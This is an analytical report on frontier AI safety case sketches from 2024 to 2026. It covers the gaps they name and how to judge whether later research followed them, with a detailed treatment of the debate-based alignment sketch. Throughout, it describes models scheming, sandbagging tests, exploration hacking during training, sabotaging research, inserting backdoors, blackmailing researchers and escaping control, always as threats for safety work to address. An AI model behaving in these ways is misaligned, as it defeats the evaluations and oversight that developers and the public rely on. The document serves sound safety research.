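# Research that followed the gaps named in frontier AI safety case sketches, 2024 to 2026

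## What the sketches are and which gaps they named

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to build a system or put it into service. In 2024 government researchers, AI companies and nonprofits began to sketch safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most of these sketches dealt with models more capable than any that existed, so the writers had to assume evidence that nobody had yet collected. They were fairly open about which evidence was missing.

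The gaps named in the sketches read like a list of research to be done, and several authors intended them that way. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published work on many of the same problems. It is much less clear whether the sketches influenced that work, because researchers had already been studying some of these problems for years.

### Safety cases, sketches and templates

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that a product was safe by following design rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, since a firm could follow the rules without thinking through how its system might fail. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that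 it is safe. There is little empirical evidence on whether this works better. Most practitioners think safety cases are effective, while critics reply that a bad one gives false assurance.

Most AI authors borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe. AISI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), quoted the standard in an August 2024 statement, *Safety cases at AISI*. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) credits the wording to AISI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, cites AISI's statement beside the same definition. These citations show that AISI influenced at least the vocabulary of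 later work.

Buhl and colleagues split a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. In their illustration, a developer wants to offer a model to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model does not cross any of several "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to break the model. Under the scope, the case expires once improvements in prompting, supporting software or further training exceed what it allowed for, and the developer then has to write a new one.

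A safety case also differs from a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for testing its models and deciding when they need more protection. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues counted more than 11 such frameworks in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an AISI post from February 2025. A framework covers every model a company makes, while a safety case has to explain why a particular model is safe, including why following the framework would be enough to make it safe.

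A safety case sketch outlines a safety case for a future or hypothetical system, with some of the evidence assumed or missing. Many of the AI sketches are diagrams in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A broad claim at the top splits into narrower claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. The diagrams also include "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the argument. This format makes gaps easy to spot. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) leaves the evidence boxes blank for two claims it could not support, and describes one of those claims as "mostly a hunch". Such gaps are useful information in a sketch, though they would not be acceptable in a safety case submitted to a nuclear regulator.

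A template is an argument structure that a developer can fill in with the details of its own model. AISI expected the field to need both sketches and templates. Whoever writes a sketch has to guess at details, such as what kind of access the testers have and where the model will run. Those details make the argument easier to attack and applicable to fewer systems than a template would be. Authors do not always distinguish between the two terms. Later work has moved towards general argument structures, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a library of reusable templates.

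Researchers sketched safety cases before they could write full ones because the main argument available in 2024 would stop working as models improved, and its replacement was not ready. Developers could mostly rely on an inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Anthropic explains why this is hard to replace. Once a developer can no longer rule out that its model could cheat on a safety test, the tests that would normally settle whether the model is dangerous are open to the same cheating, and so are the monitoring systems if another copy of the model runs them. Nobody had methods to solve this problem. AISI therefore said that anyone writing a case without the inability argument in 2024 would have to make assumptions about future experiments, but it argued for starting anyway, well before the models that would need one arrived.

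### What AISI said the sketches were for

AISI published its statement on 23 August 2024, according to its listing. By then, two companies had written safety cases into their policies for advanced models. Anthropic promised "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind promised a safety case checked by a red team, a group that tries to break the protections. AISI wanted to become a hub for research on sketches. It would write some itself, bring together companies and nonprofits working on others, and have people challenge the results to find open questions.

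AISI intended the sketches to help guide research. It wrote that mapping the evidence and open research behind each safety method "will inform prioritisation and planning", including decisions about where extra effort should go. It did not expect the 2024 sketches to inspire much confidence as safety arguments. It also hoped that public sketches would clarify several disagreements, including whether models would ever try to subvert their own safety training and whether humans could supervise models more capable than themselves.

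AISI said that it had already started collaborations with:

- two frontier AI companies, which it did not name
- Apollo Research, on evaluations that use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings)
- Redwood Research, on AI control and the threats it addresses
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, on types of evidence
- another unnamed organisation, on automated AI safety

It planned further work on "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that aim for quantitative guarantees, and was hiring machine learning researchers to work on the sketches.

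The date of this statement matters because it shows that AISI intended to steer research before most of the sketches existed. It does not show that AISI succeeded. Most of the partners were specialists in the topics listed beside their names, and Redwood had been working on AI control before AISI wrote about safety cases for control.

### The sketches

The earliest of the group is not a case for any one system. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, published in March, set out how a developer might defend the claim that deploying its AI systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They sorted the possible arguments into four types:

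- **Inability:** the systems could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** they could not cause it given the restrictions around them.
- **Trustworthiness:** they could cause it, but reliably behave as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the systems to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved. Most later sketches use this classification. They also rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well each would hold up for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

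In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through the easiest of the four types for hacking. They argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot lift an attacker to a higher level of skill. The evidence comes from proxy tasks, tests that stand in for the dangerous activity. In its post of 14 November 2024, AISI called the template a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also need arguments about people and organisations, such as whether the company has a good safety culture.

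The same month brought a paper led by Apollo Research. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding this from them. Their top claim is that a model is unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes by scheming. They break the probability of such an outcome into three factors:

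P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can try to show that any one of these factors is small. The authors thought the science behind the middle factor was too immature to support a safety case on its own. All of their main arguments are also vulnerable to sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test.

Anthropic's three sketches, also from November 2024, are about a hypothetical developer that wants to deploy a model at "AI Safety Level 4". Anthropic had not yet defined that level, but expected it to cover abilities such as autonomous AI research. The post's overall claim is that the developer can prevent sabotage by the model. The first sketch relies on interpretability, and the third tries to show that a common form of training does not reward deception. Roger Grosse wrote the post, according to the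 forum notice *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. The post states that it is not company policy and that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

Anthropic's second sketch and *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, 2025) both rely on AI control, which means assuming that a model may be hostile and trying to limit the damage it could do.

In May 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving added the debate sketch, based on a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer before a judge. The method is meant to make honest answers the winning strategy. The sketch's top claim is that an AI research assistant trained this way and used inside an AI company will not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as sabotaged research. Buhl and colleagues describe it as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, and the first to rely mainly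 on theory about training instead of test results. The approach fails if the model avoids certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking.

Also in May 2025, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which deals with human criminals rather than rogue models. They assume that the model has dangerous knowledge and claim that safeguards such as refusals and account bans keep the expected large-scale harm below a set threshold.

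Unlike the others, Google DeepMind's safety case concerns a real model. Phuong and colleagues argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A six-person outside team examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers praised its clarity but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

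### The named gaps

The sketches state their gaps under "Limitations", in lists of assumptions, among the defeaters or in closing suggestions for research. Anthropic's interpretability sketch relies on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can test methods for detecting or removing it. The sketch ends with a game in which a red team builds flawed models and a blue team tries to catch them.

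| No. | Named gap | Source and date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable and complete interpretability features | Anthropic, November 2024 | Features are the internal patterns that interpretability tools pick out. They may shift during a long task, and the tools may miss the ones that matter. |
| 2 | Realistic model organisms | Anthropic, November 2024 | Real misalignment may arise in ways unlike the flaws that researchers train in on purpose. |
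| 3 | Win conditions for red-team games | Anthropic, November 2024 | It is unclear how often the blue team must win, or which attacks are fair. |
| 4 | Review of private logs | Anthropic, November 2024 | Researchers need to read a transcript to interpret an alarm, and promises of privacy to users can prevent this. |
| 5 | Faithful written reasoning | Anthropic, November 2024 | The reasoning that a model writes down may not match the reasoning behind its behaviour. |
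| 6 | Exploration hacking | Anthropic, November 2024; Buhl and colleagues (debate), May 2025 | No robust method shows that a model in training is not passing up strategies that would earn high reward. |
| 7 | Obfuscated arguments and stability | Buhl and colleagues (debate), May 2025 | A debater may win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find. The proposed remedy is useful only on questions where small changes in probability estimates leave the answer intact. |
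| 8 | Systematic human error | Buhl and colleagues (debate), May 2025 | Random mistakes by human judges should average out in training. Shared biases will not, and the tolerable level of bias is unknown. |
| 9 | High-stakes settings | Buhl and colleagues (debate), May 2025 | The argument fails where a few bad actions could cause a disaster. |
| 10 | Proxy tasks that track real harm | Goemans and colleagues, November 2024; Balesni and colleagues, November 2024 | Test scores have to predict what a model could do in the world, and reliable data on human attackers are scarce. |
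| 11 | Complete coverage of risks | Goemans and colleagues, November 2024; Balesni and colleagues, November 2024 | No agreed procedure shows that a developer has considered every relevant ability and route to harm. |
| 12 | Full elicitation, including sandbagging | Balesni and colleagues, November 2024 | Testers have to bring out a model's best performance, even from a model that is holding back. |
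| 13 | Procedures for updating and reviewing cases | Buhl and colleagues (overview), October 2024; Goemans and colleagues, November 2024 | Developers and regulators lack the processes and capacity to review cases, and each case needs a protocol for revising it as threats change. |

Some gaps are easier to work on than others. For exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues list six possible approaches, including training a second model to predict the returns to further exploration and retraining one debater while holding the other fixed. A researcher could start on any of these now. Gap 3 is harder. Anthropic asks what to conclude if the red team wins one round, the blue team improves its methods, and the blue team then wins every round after that. More experiments would help a little, but somebody eventually has to decide what counts as passing. The rounds are also expensive, and because only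 a few kinds of model organism are available, the blue team may just get good at catching those.

Gap 10 takes a different form in the misuse case. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to show that the red team is more competent, on average, than the novice criminals it stands in for, and that its list of harmful requests resembles what those criminals would ask. They consider the method practical, so the gap is more a demand for evidence than an admission that no one knows how to get it. Still, a developer without good evidence for either claim cannot complete the safety case.

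Many of the gaps are also older than the sketches. The debate sketch cites the 2018 paper in which Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed debate, and Beth Barnes's 2020 description of the obfuscated arguments problem. Balesni and colleagues likewise cite earlier papers on sandbagging and on fine-tuning, the extra training that might overcome it. The sketches added a place for each problem in an argument, so that a reader can see which safety claim fails if the problem isn't solved. That could well change research priorities. But because the problems were already known, a later paper on obfuscated arguments or sandbagging might have appeared without the sketches, so it is weak evidence of their influence.

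The sketches share too many authors for a gap that appears in several of them to count as independently confirmed. Joshua Clymer worked on four of the papers: the March 2024 classification, the scheming paper, the misuse case and the 2025 control sketch. Korbak and Irving worked on three each, and Irving also wrote AISI's August 2024 statement. Anthropic thanks AISI for several rounds of feedback on its three sketches. The sketches agree partly because they came from a small group of people who read each other's drafts.

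Engineers outside the group found different problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that the AISI work built directly on the March 2024 classification and drifted away from established practice, in which a safety case accompanies a system through its whole life. The AI versions tend to justify a model after the developer has finished it. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case raised similarly basic complaints. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the case never defines "severe harm" and leaves unclear whether "internal deployment" means a few research teams or all of Google. Neither point counts as a named gap in the table, because the reviewers found them and the case itself did not list them.

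## How to tell redirected research from relabelled research

When a study addresses a gap some months after a sketch named it, the sketch may have prompted the study, or the researchers may already have been doing the same work and only changed how they described it. Such relabelling happens wherever a topic attracts money. A writer in Slate (2016) recalled that chemists, physicists and even some biologists became "nanotechnologists" almost overnight once the word helped to win grants, and that some of them still admit in private that it is a convenient label for what they have been doing for years. Researchers can also relabel their work by leaving words out. Government Executive (2026) reported on a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who avoids the phrase "climate change" in grant proposals, because proposals that obviously study its effects get through without the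 phrase.

In *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel reviewed research on how funding affects what scientists study and concluded that targeted money produces both "window dressing" and more work on the intended topic. In one comparison they describe, Dutch scientists used national priority programmes to expand their specialties in the direction the government wanted, while Canadian scientists treated such programmes as another way to pay for existing work. Counting grants on the priority topics could easily have missed this difference.

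### The four grades

Each follow-up to a named gap gets one of four grades. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | What the record has to show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected | A sketch brought in people, money or a question that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. | A complexity theorist who has never worked on AI reads the debate sketch and takes up the obfuscated arguments problem. |
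| Rescoped | The line of work existed before the sketch, and the sketch changed its question, assumptions or success test. | A team that studies sandbagging stops reporting average scores and starts testing whether a model could hide enough ability to defeat a safety case. |
| Relabelled | The same people were already doing the same work, and only the justification changed. | A lab repeats its earlier debate experiments and adds a paragraph about safety cases to the introduction. |
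| Unlinked | The work addresses a named gap, but nothing in the record connects it to a sketch. | A university group publishes a defence against exploration hacking and cites only papers on reinforcement learning. |

Five questions assign the grade:

1. Does the later work cite the sketch, or describe the gap in the sketch's terms?
2. Had the same people published the same method before the sketch?
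3. Did the question, the assumptions or the success test (the result that would count as solving the problem) change afterwards?
4. Did people or money move?
5. Is there a rival cause that explains the change equally well?

A citation in a list of related papers is not enough to connect the choice of problem to the sketch. Where there is a connection, the grade depends mostly on the team's earlier publications. If the team had already published the method, the follow-up is "rescoped" if its question, assumptions or success test changed to fit the sketch, and "relabelled" if only the introduction changed. If the team had no earlier work on the problem, the follow-up may be "redirected", but that grade also needs evidence of what the sketch changed, such as a grant call that names the gap, a researcher's account of the project they dropped, or a question that appears in the sketch and nowhere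 earlier. If the evidence fits two grades equally well, the follow-up gets the one that credits the sketch with less.

The third question is the most useful for separating rescoped from relabelled research. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) similarly distinguishes the strategies researchers use to get resources from the changes they make to the content of their research. A new introduction may only be a way to get resources, whereas a new success test changes the content if the researchers apply it.

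### Evidence that eliminates and evidence that confirms

The cleanest way to measure redirection is to compare researchers who were given an incentive to change topic with similar researchers who were not. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, did this using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sets aside roughly $2–3 million at a time for work on narrow topics such as therapies for opioid abuse. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more papers than the losers, and on topics closer to that of the funding call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

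Nobody can run this comparison for the safety case sketches, because the whole field could read them. That leaves methods for explaining a single case, such as process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. Collier sorts tests of a claim by whether the claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

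A "hoop" test is one that the claim must pass if it is true. If the sketch redirected a project, the project must have started or changed after its researchers could have seen the sketch, at least in draft. Passing this test proves very little, since a great deal of AI research started after 2024 for other reasons. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as a dated planning note in which a team drops one project for another because of a gap in a sketch. Such a note would nearly prove the claim, but most redirected projects would not leave one in public, so its absence is only slight evidence against the claim.

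Most of the available evidence is weaker than either. An ordinary citation is what Collier calls a "straw in the wind", a clue that is neither necessary nor sufficient. He also describes a "doubly decisive" test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but warns that social scientists rarely eliminate an explanation for good.

Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, estimates probabilities for a very similar problem, whether one organisation's document influenced another's strategy. She starts with 50% confidence that it did. Broad agreement between the two documents has a 95% chance of appearing if the influence was real and a 50% chance if it was not, so finding it raises her confidence only to 66%. Not finding it would lower her confidence to about 9%. Large amounts of identical text have a 50% chance of appearing if the influence was real and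 a 5% chance if it was not. Finding them raises her confidence to 91%, while not finding them lowers it to about 34%.

Process tracing needs a hypothesis about how the influence worked, and contribution analysis is a way to build one. John Mayne set out the method in *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief from ILAC, an agricultural research initiative. He asks for evidence that a programme had a plausible theory of how it would produce results, that people carried out the programme, that the expected chain of results followed, and that the evaluator has weighed other influences. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016) combines the two methods and reports that they worked better together than alone in evaluating a teaching programme for girls.

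For the sketches, the chain would be that a funder or researcher reads about a named gap, starts or changes a project, and the project produces a result that somebody can put back into the safety case. Mayne also separates what a programme controls from what it influences directly or indirectly. AISI controls its own staff's research, directly influences the people it funds, and indirectly influences a company's internal research. A claim about the company therefore needs better evidence than a claim about an AISI grant.

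### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a team publishes a study of exploration hacking that cites the debate sketch, and the team had published a similar method before the sketch appeared. This example is invented, and its numbers are guesses chosen to show how the two facts combine.

The prior probability that the sketch redirected the work, before looking at either fact, is 30%. It is below 50% because changing direction appears to be hard for scientists. Myers estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. His later paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), also concludes that the costs of switching are large, and a summary from the American Economic Association notes that scientists respond much more readily to calls close to their existing work. These findings come from biomedicine, where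 training is long and specialised. A theorist or programmer in AI may be able to switch more easily, which is a reason not to start much lower than 30%.

Redirected work has an 80% chance of citing the sketch, and other work has a 40% chance. The citation is therefore twice as likely under redirection. The earlier publication points the other way: 20% of redirected projects would have one, against 80% of the rest. The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

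- Prior odds: 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43
- Effect of the citation: 0.8 / 0.4 = 2
- Effect of the earlier publication: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
- Final odds: 0.43 × 2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21
- Final probability: 0.21 / 1.21 ≈ 18%

The citation alone would have raised the probability from 30% to 46%, but the earlier publication lowers it to 18%. The remaining 82% covers the other three grades. To choose among them, a reader would have to compare the team's questions and success tests before and after the sketch.

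The result depends heavily on how often researchers cite a sketch that did not redirect them. With everything else fixed:

| Chance that other work cites the sketch | Probability that the sketch redirected this study |
|---|---|
| 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% |

Nobody has measured how often research that cites safety case sketches was relabelled rather than redirected. Relabelling is probably common among people who know the sketches' authors, since citing a colleague's paper takes little effort.

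Multiplying the two effects also assumes that, once we know whether the sketch redirected the work, the earlier publication does not change the chance of a citation. That is doubtful here, because a team that has already published on exploration hacking is more likely to know about the debate sketch and cite it for ordinary scholarly reasons. If such a team had a 60% rather than a 40% chance of citing the sketch without being redirected, the probability that the sketch redirected the work would fall from 18% to about 13%.

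### Rival causes

Research that grew after a sketch named a gap may have grown anyway. Gläser and Laudel describe a dispute over a Spanish scheme, introduced in 1989, that raised the salaries of academics who published in international journals. Publications rose afterwards, and one group of researchers credited the scheme. Critics then found a similar rise among researchers whom the scheme did not cover. A similar check for the sketches would compare the gaps they named with safety problems that no sketch named. If work on those other problems grew just as fast, the sketches probably didn't cause the growth in work on the named gaps.

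The main rival causes are:

- **Existing momentum.** The researchers had already identified the problem and would have reached this step anyway.
- **More capable models.** Better models make some experiments possible for the first time and make the risks more pressing. AISI explains its own funding of technical research by pointing to a fast-growing gap between what AI can do and the available protections.
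- **Other lists of problems.** The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by UK AISI, tells applicants to look at lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research as well.
- **Other money.** The same programme has backers including Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, any of which might have paid for similar work without a sketch.
- **Company commitments.** Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put safety cases into their policies before most of the sketches appeared, so their staff already had a reason to collect the evidence.
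- **Incidents.** Security incidents involving AI agents in 2026 gave companies an independent reason to study some of the same failures.
- **Accident and curiosity.** Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who commonly changed course between winning a grant and publishing, often because of a failed experiment or a lucky find.

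A sketch may have influenced a project even if another cause did too. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes rival explanations that exclude each other from those that contribute independently to the same outcome. When explanations are independent, confirming one does not test the other. For example, a philanthropist's money and a question raised in a sketch may both have shaped a project. The project can still count as redirected, but only if there is evidence that the sketch contributed.

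### Where the tests can go wrong

The people who write sketches often run the programmes that follow. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate sketch, described a new AISI team that was both writing safety cases and funding alignment research in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk posted in April 2025. If a programme like this cites the sketch, that is almost no evidence that the sketch redirected its research, because the authors would cite their own paper anyway. Shared staff make influence more plausible, since the people who found the gap can fund work on it, but the overlap doesn't show that the sketch changed their minds. The talk already covered debate and exploration hacking a month before Buhl and colleagues published the sketch, so the plan and the sketch may both have come from the same earlier thinking.

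Matching topics are weak evidence too, because many of the named gaps are older than the sketches. UK AISI's list of research questions for grant applicants has a separate heading for questions on which the institute knows of no prior work, which suggests that prior work exists on many of the others. The institute has also said that its listed problems were not new. A match between a later paper's topic and a named gap is therefore close to Befani's example of broad agreement between documents, where only the absence of agreement would be informative.

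A third problem is searching only for successes. Befani uses the term "search confirmation bias" for cases where an evaluator investigates the favoured organisation's contacts more thoroughly than anyone else's. Someone who starts with papers that cite a sketch will find a lot of apparent influence and miss every gap that nobody worked on. Starting from the gaps and looking for a response to each one avoids this. The danger grows as weak evidence accumulates. Befani calculates that six independent clues, each only one and a half times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, would raise confidence from 50% to 92%. But six citations by people who share drafts and co-authors are not independent, and together they may be little stronger as evidence than one.

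Unpublished planning can cause the opposite error. An AI company could read a sketch, move engineers onto one of its gaps and never mention the sketch in public. The resulting paper would be graded "unlinked". That grade therefore means only that the public record contains no connection, and it is less reliable for companies than for public funders, which publish their calls and grants.

### The case for rescoping

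Redirected work is not necessarily more useful than follow-ups with lower grades. Another paper restating the obfuscated arguments problem, for example, would not have helped much, but a sketch can make a familiar problem more precise by stating which assumption a proof needs, or how much error in human judgement the safety argument can tolerate. Specialists who already understand the problem are well placed to use that information. If Myers is right about the cost of changing direction, a funder may also get more for its money by paying these specialists to adjust their work slightly than by paying newcomers to start from nothing.

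This argument seems right about value, although Myers himself found that targeted funding may more than repay its extra cost by attracting more productive scientists. The grades measure only how much a sketch changed the research. Rescoped work can be more valuable than redirected work, but it is easier to claim falsely, because a team can adopt the language of a safety case and go on running the same experiment. The grade therefore requires a visible difference between the team's success tests before and after the sketch.

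## Research agendas written from the sketches

The clearest written link between a sketch and a research plan comes from AISI's Alignment Team, which produced both. In early May 2025, AISI published a research agenda covering all of its work, and the next day the team explained the alignment part in a forum post. The team said it would choose what to study by writing up a promising alignment proposal as a safety case sketch, leaving holes wherever evidence was missing. It would then restate the holes as well-defined problems in established fields, such as theoretical computer science, and pay specialists who did not yet work on alignment to solve them.

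The team presented this as a way to coordinate research. The most useful problem to solve depends on what everyone else is working on, and researchers who can't see how the problems fit together tend to choose ones that are elegant or easy to test. With a map of the full argument, many people could work on separate pieces at once. The team thought existing problems alone could support a tenfold increase in the number of alignment theorists.

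Debate was the first proposal to go through this process. Buhl and colleagues submitted their sketch on 6 May 2025, at almost the same time as the agenda, and Pfau had mentioned a draft in his April talk. They state in their conclusion that writing the sketch gave them ideas for further research, and that these ideas formed the basis of the agenda's alignment section. So if the sketch changed the team's plans, it did so during drafting, before it was published.

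### The four claims and the problems under them

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company running two copies of a slightly superhuman research assistant. One answers developers' questions and cannot run code. The other spends perhaps 12 hours inside an offline datacentre, working on a research question that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The sketch is mainly about whether the copy in the datacentre would sabotage the research.

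To show that it would not, the developer has to defend four claims. The Alignment Team's post lists thirteen open problems, and twelve of them fit under a single claim:

| Claim | Open problems on the team's list |
|---|---|
| Training taught the model to play the debate game well. | Build model organisms of exploration hacking; measure exploration hacking; use learning theory to find inputs that trigger bad behaviour |
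| The game rewards correct answers, if the model plays it well enough. | Check whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice; check whether instability is a problem in practice; find theorems that turn unstable computations into stable ones; show that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability; define honesty formally; design the human judging; settle details of the new debate protocol |
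| The model's behaviour stays similar in deployment. | None |
| Being right most of the time is enough for safety. | Define "unexploitable search"; test methods for it |

The thirteenth problem is to run debates with people or current AI systems to see whether the method works at all, which is relevant to both claims about the game.

The model's error rate, meaning the share of its answers that are wrong, connects the four claims. Training should bring this rate down to ε′, and further training during deployment should keep it below a slightly higher level, ε. The developer then argues that a model with error rate ε cannot do serious damage.

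Showing that the model plays well means showing that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could expect a higher reward by changing its policy. A proof would have to establish that such a pair of debaters can exist with realistic computing power. The developer can see fairly easily when training has stopped improving the model, but showing that it stopped at the right equilibrium is much harder. The model might be stuck at a poor one, or it might be exploration hacking. Training might also take far too long, because spelling out knowledge that a model has picked up from many examples could require an enormous tree of arguments.

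The claim that the game rewards correct answers poses a different difficulty because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges to settle each branch. M could not be run in practice. A debate follows a single branch, much as one game of Go between strong players gives evidence about which moves were best without anyone playing out the alternatives. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers remain mostly true after small errors in the probabilities.

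Obfuscated arguments could stop debate from matching M, and instability could make M's slightly altered answers false. The team suspected that it could relax the stability requirement. Most long computations have at least one fragile step, but an accidental mistake there should usually do less harm than a strategic one, so a proof that rules out only deliberate mistakes might need less stability. A formal definition of honesty could help for a similar reason, because debate currently aims for correct answers, which is a stricter standard than honesty.

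The judges are the other weak point. In reply to a comment on the post, a team member suggested assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The debate protocol would then test whether the final answer could flip depending on which questions those are, and report uncertainty if it could. This is still a big assumption, but a weaker one than assuming that people's errors are unbiased.

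To keep the model's behaviour similar in deployment, the company continues to hold debates about its outputs and retrains it at regular intervals. Buhl and colleagues borrow a mathematical bound for this. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss grows at most in proportion to:

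ρk√T + ρε′T

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision. As T grows, the part from slow retraining shrinks towards zero, but the part from leftover errors stays at ρε′. Because retraining never removes this second part, the argument works only where ρ is small, and high-stakes settings remain a gap.

The claim that being mostly right is enough requires that sabotaging a research project take at least Z bad actions, where Z is well above the number the model is expected to take. If a model takes 2,000 actions in one run and 0.5% of them are bad (both numbers are invented), the developer should expect about ten bad actions, so Z needs to be well above ten. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible result, because nobody can tell in advance where the reward signal will fail. Even with this assumption, this count of bad actions is too low if the model can coordinate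 across resets, and Z may be smaller than it looks if many slightly misleading choices add up.

"Unexploitable search" is meant to address tasks that have many acceptable answers. A request to write a program, for example, has a vast number, and a model with a hidden aim could pick the ones that leave an opening for a later attack. The team wanted a way to sample acceptable answers with enough of the right kind of randomness to prevent this.

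Seven of the thirteen problems on the list concern whether the game rewards correct answers. None is specifically about behaviour changing in deployment, although the team discusses that danger elsewhere in the post. The list also omits several threats that Buhl and colleagues mention, including the question-answering copy blackmailing researchers, malicious code in the datacentre's output and the model escaping. They set some of these aside to keep the sketch simple. Because the agenda is built around one training method, it is also open to the complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that such work neglects the rest of a system's life cycle.

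### Were the problems new?

UK AISI said these problems were "not novel to the safety case sketch", but that the sketch clarified exactly what researchers needed to solve and what they could assume while doing so.

The team's own example of a problem scoped this way was eliciting bad contexts, which Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) had described in the January post *Eliciting Bad Contexts*. They imagined an AI agent that behaves innocently in one context but "knows" of a related context in which it would, for example, insert a backdoor into code. The task is to find the second context given the first. They thought researchers would need access to the model's internals to search for it, but could confirm that they had found it just by reading the model's output.

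According to the May agenda, isolating this problem gives people who study a model's internals a narrower target than decoding an entire network, and lets people who study debate assume a solution and get on with their own work.

But the January post had already covered most of this scope. The authors had named debate as an application. If exploration hacking led the debaters to avoid a counterargument that would change the winner, a method for eliciting bad contexts could find it. The authors had also explained how to check a solution and conceded that their observation "isn't very novel".

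The later work added some ideas. Buhl and colleagues proposed using the same method to generate training data that resembles deployment, which might help in high-stakes settings. The Alignment Team also suggested an approach from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that the team thought applied better to neural networks than standard learning theory. Researchers would use it to ask what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour.

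The sketch also made the success test clearer. A reader of the January post had objected that enough optimisation of the input can make a language model say almost anything, so the existence of a bad context reveals little about the model. One of the post's authors agreed that this was a problem and said they had no full answer. Buhl and colleagues partly avoid the problem by testing for something easier to define than "bad behaviour". If the reward signal is mostly trustworthy, they argue, the developer only needs evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried.

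This example supports the team's admission that the problems were old, but only modestly supports its claim about scope. It may also be an unfair test, because the January post may have been an early product of the debate sketch. Irving co-wrote both, had been writing about safety cases since 2024, and may already have been planning an alignment safety case in January. Nothing public shows when drafting of the sketch began.

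Other problems on the list are hard to credit to the sketch for a different reason, which is that researchers could have reached them without it. The stability problems come from the new debate protocol, and anyone trying to prove that the protocol works would have run into them. Pfau hoped that replacing debate with another method of supervising superhuman models would lead to the same sub-problems. A reader of the May post who didn't expect debate to work agreed that many of them would be useful anyway. That makes the problems more worth working on, but also more likely to have been found by another route.

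The question of what counts as one "action" by the model in the datacentre probably did come from the sketch. The developer has to compare the number of bad actions with Z, so the answer matters. Buhl and colleagues raise the question in their discussion, but it is not on the team's list of thirteen.

The most direct evidence of influence is in the comments, where a team member wrote that the exercise had made them think exploration hacking might be a larger share of the problem than they had believed. Public accounts of a sketch changing a researcher's mind are rare, but this one comes from someone with a stake in the method.

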